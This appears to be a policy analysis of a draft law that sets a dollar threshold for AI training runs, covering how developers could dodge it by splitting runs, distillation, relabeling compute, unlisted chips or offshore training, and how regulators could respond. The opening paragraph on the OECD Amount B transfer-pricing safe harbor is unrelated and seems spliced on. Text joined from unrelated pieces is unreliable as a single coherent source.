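The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has a newer safe harbor for companies that distribute a related company's goods. Some countries with few tax officials reported that 30% to 70% of their transfer pricing disputes concerned such routine distribution, according to Mazars' *Latest developments in Amount B (BEPS 2.0)*. Under the safe harbor, a distributor looks up its profit margin in a table based on its industry, assets and operating expenses. A further check on operating expenses limits extreme results, according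 to RegFollower, a tax news site.

The approach is meant to reduce paperwork and free tax officials for riskier cases, according to the OECD's *Consolidated Report on Amount B* (2025). It is too early to tell how much it saves, because countries could apply it only to financial years starting in 2025 or later. Each country can make it optional, make it compulsory or not adopt it, so two countries may still disagree about the same sale. The United States was still working toward adoption in September 2026, according to *US path to amount B adoption* (Chung, 2026), an article sponsored by the accounting firm Deloitte. Companies can also dispute who qualifies, because the approach excludes distributors that take on significant risks or own valuable intangibles.

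The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among "the most advanced", but a developer can rebut this with evidence such as benchmark results. Officials therefore don't have to test every large model before they can regulate it. They must still decide which models meet the standard, which the European Commission expects to keep rising. The developer's duties continue while officials consider its arguments, so it gains little from a weak challenge. The draft would work the same way.

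### The example run under four arrangements

The example run uses 43.2 million chip-hours, which the regulator prices at $3.00 each, a market rent invented for this example. The third column shows what a developer could report if the law accepted the developer's own books or counted only cash.

| Arrangement | Terms | Cost without the rule | Cost with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | six-year life, no charge for capital | $49.7 million | $129.6 million |
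| Rented at a discount | 40% below market rent | $77.8 million | $129.6 million |
| Paid in credits | no cash | $0 | $129.6 million |
| Leased from an affiliate | $0.20 per chip-hour | $8.6 million | $129.6 million |

The rule moves all four developers from below the threshold to above it. A mistake in the rate would also affect all four together. If the regulator published $2.25, every version of the run would cost $97.2 million and none would be covered. Developers that now negotiate separately with their suppliers would have a common interest in persuading the regulator to lower the rate, which is a good reason to base it on signed contracts and publish the calculation.

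### Splitting the run between companies

Two companies could try to get around the rule by splitting the run, with one training the model for 60 days at a cost of $86.4 million and the other finishing it for $43.2 million. This fails if the companies share an owner or have a partnership agreement, because the draft treats them as one developer. It also fails if the first company privately sells the partly trained model to an unrelated company, because the buyer has to count the cost of every training job, back to the one that started from random weights.

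The split succeeds if the first company publishes its model and an unrelated company uses it without any agreement between them. The second company then counts only $43.2 million.

Under EU guidelines, an outsider that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below that level, according to its *General FAQ*. A cost rule could likewise require a developer to add the full cost of an open model if the developer's own work cost more than a third as much. In the example, the second stage cost half as much as the first, so the total would be $129.6 million.

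Closing this gap would impose little burden, because no company could cross the threshold this way without spending at least $25 million of its own, a third of the cost of a $75 million open model. If nobody knew what the original model cost, the regulator could follow the EU guidelines and substitute a third of the threshold, or $33.3 million.

A company could also get around the rule by splitting one product into four specialist models that cost $90 million each. Its yearly statement would show $360 million of training, but each run would pass its audit. Adding together the costs of models that work as one product would prevent this, but it would lead to arguments about what counts as one product. A company that offers four unrelated models in one app would object, with some justification.

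### Starting from the developer's own model

Under the draft, a developer can't keep a base model's cost out of the count by publishing the model first. Casper and colleagues would make a developer count its own recent open releases, and suggest a period of perhaps six months before the new project begins. A developer could then leave out the base by waiting seven months. The draft has no time limit, so the base always counts. EU guidelines similarly treat everything a developer later does to its model as part of the same model. Removing the time limit adds little work, because the developer only has to keep old logs.

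Using the old model as a teacher works much better. The new model learns from the teacher's answers and doesn't take its parameters, so the draft doesn't count the cost of training the teacher. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that reusing a model this way can cut the computing needed for a new one to as little as about a tenth. With that reduction, a developer could match the example model for about $13.0 million.

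Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for the saving from distillation. If a regulator multiplied the cost of every student model by ten, this one would be counted at $129.6 million, but an honest company's first $13 million project with a rented teacher would also be counted at about $130 million. The original RAISE Act had a simpler rule, a separate $5 million threshold for distilled models. But it applied only when the teacher was a frontier model, so a developer with a $95 million teacher would have escaped it.

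### Relabeling training as research or customer service

The draft doesn't count separate experiments, which gives a developer a reason to label part of its training as an experiment. If it files 13.2 million of the example's chip-hours under research, the run appears to take 30 million hours and cost $90.0 million, which puts it in the range for a full audit. The auditor can calculate from the size of the model and the amount of text that training took about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. To do that in 30 million hours, the chips would have had to run at 57.6% of their peak speed, rather than the 40% they reached. Some developers do achieve such speeds, so the auditor would need the training log to settle the matter. The log and the saved copies of the model should be enough to show that the hours were mislabeled.

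The rule does not count genuine experiments. If a developer spends $60 million learning how to train a model and $70 million training it, the developer reports only the $70 million. The EU guidelines make a similar exception for exploratory research whose only product is knowledge. A threshold for company-wide spending is a better way to include experiments.

Relabeling training as customer service is harder to catch. A developer can generate answers for reinforcement learning on the same machines that serve its customers, and no formula gives the number of answers the training should have needed. Relabeling only $29.6 million of the example run's cost would bring it down to the threshold. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third of it for serving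 customers. $29.6 million is a third of 1% of that bill.

Better logs would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers record every job's chip-hours and type, and whether the output of customer-facing work feeds into training. An outside auditor would check the records. Dean and Larsen designed this scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, and they consider the basic version too easy to game. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. On an $8.9 billion bill, a 6% error is $534 million, more than five times the threshold.

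An auditor therefore can't rely on company-wide totals to enforce a threshold for one model, and would have to trace individual jobs, starting with those that contributed to the model's training. If the records and checks took ten people, at the $330,000 a year assumed earlier for research staff, they would cost $3.3 million a year, or about 2.5% of the cost of the run. That might be worth paying at a mid-sized developer, but the largest developers would gain little from hiding one run if they had others well above $100 million.

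A developer can also actually shift computing from training to running the model for customers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model given 100 to 1,000 times more computing for each answer can usually match one that took about 100 times more computing to train. Within the limits of that tradeoff, $1.3 million of training could replace the example run. The draft would not catch this. Counting the computing that customers use would catch it, but would also catch any small model that became popular. Testing what the model can do with the extra computing switched on would be more useful than another accounting rule.

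### Using an unlisted chip

A developer that trains on its own chip could claim that the regulator has no rate for it. FEMA handles the same problem with unusual machines by supplying a rate on request. The draft would require the developer to request a rate before training. Until the regulator answered, the draft would presume a rate by taking the listed chip with the highest cost per unit of peak speed and scaling its rate to the new chip's peak speed.

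Suppose the example's chip sets the standard and a new chip has twice its peak speed. The presumed rate for the new chip is then $6.00 per chip-hour. At the same utilization, the run takes 21.6 million chip-hours and still costs $129.6 million. Both peak speeds must be for the same number format.

The developer could rebut the presumption by running a standard training job on both chips. If the new chip does only 1.5 times as much useful work as the old one, its rate falls to $4.50. A dishonest developer might slow the new chip during the test to lower its rate. At a rate of $3.00, the run would appear to cost $64.8 million. The regulator could compare the test with the speed in the real training log and correct the rate afterwards, so this attempt should fail too. Testing 1,000 of the new chips for two days would cost about $288,000 at the presumed rate.

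### Training abroad

Moving the run to an Irish affiliate does not change its cost under the draft, which counts related companies' chip-hours in every country. Hiding the affiliate's logs can raise that cost. If the affiliate has 25,000 chips, the regulator can presume that the run used all 54 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and put its cost at $162 million.

A foreign company with no domestic affiliate is a harder case. The EU AI Act applies to a developer in any country that puts its model on the EU market, and requires it to appoint a representative there. A similar clause would cover a foreign developer that sells to domestic customers. It would do little about one that publishes a model for anyone to download and ignores the regulator's letters, so this attempt to avoid the rule would succeed, at least as far as the developer is concerned.

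The EU guidelines partly cover models that reach the market through someone else's product. If the original developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the company that builds the model into a product there takes on the developer's duties. A similar American rule would give the regulator a company it could reach, but that company might be a start-up with no access to the original logs.

The regulator could spare it the calculation by publishing a list of foreign models presumed to exceed the threshold. The list would contain mistakes, because outside estimates of training cost are rough.

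### Is a uniform rate the true cost?

With a four-year chip life, the example run costs its owner $70.3 million before any charge for capital, and the rule adds $59.3 million to that. An owner could object that nobody paid the added amount. This would be a serious defect in a rule for setting a tax or a refund, but here the developer doesn't pay the difference. It writes a safety plan because it carried out a large run, and getting a good deal on chips doesn't make the run smaller.

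The objection does apply to the level of the threshold. If legislators choose $100 million with owners' costs in mind, a rule that uses market rates will cover smaller runs than they intended. At the example's prices, a run that costs its owner $100 million would cost about $184 million at market rent, so legislators could set the threshold there instead.

A uniform rate is the same for every developer using the same hardware, but it varies between chips. Old chips rent for less than new ones, so a developer that trains on old hardware gets a lower rate.

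### Is the rule a compute threshold in dollars?

This objection is mostly right. For one type of chip in one year, the rule is simply a limit on chip-hours.

A cost limit still differs from a limit on operations, because slow work such as reinforcement learning counts for more per operation and because the same cost allows more operations as chips get cheaper.

Because the draft counts only computing, it can miss expensive projects. Casper and colleagues want separate cost and compute thresholds partly because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can pay people to write data, which takes no computing, instead of generating it with a model, which costs less but takes a lot of computing. A developer that spent $60 million on chips and $200 million on expert writers would be below the draft's threshold, although almost nobody else could afford the same project. Counting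 data purchases at their invoice price would fix this, but it would bring back disputes about suppliers related to the developer and licenses shared among several models.

A separate compute threshold would only partly protect against fraud, because a developer that deletes 10 million chip-hours from its logs lowers its reported cost and can lower its reported operations count too. Invoices and electricity bills would still provide some independent evidence.

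A legislature that only wants to find the largest runs should count operations, which avoids having to set rates. A dollar limit is worth the extra work if lawmakers want the number of operations allowed under it to rise as computing gets cheaper, so that the law still applies only to companies that can easily afford to comply.
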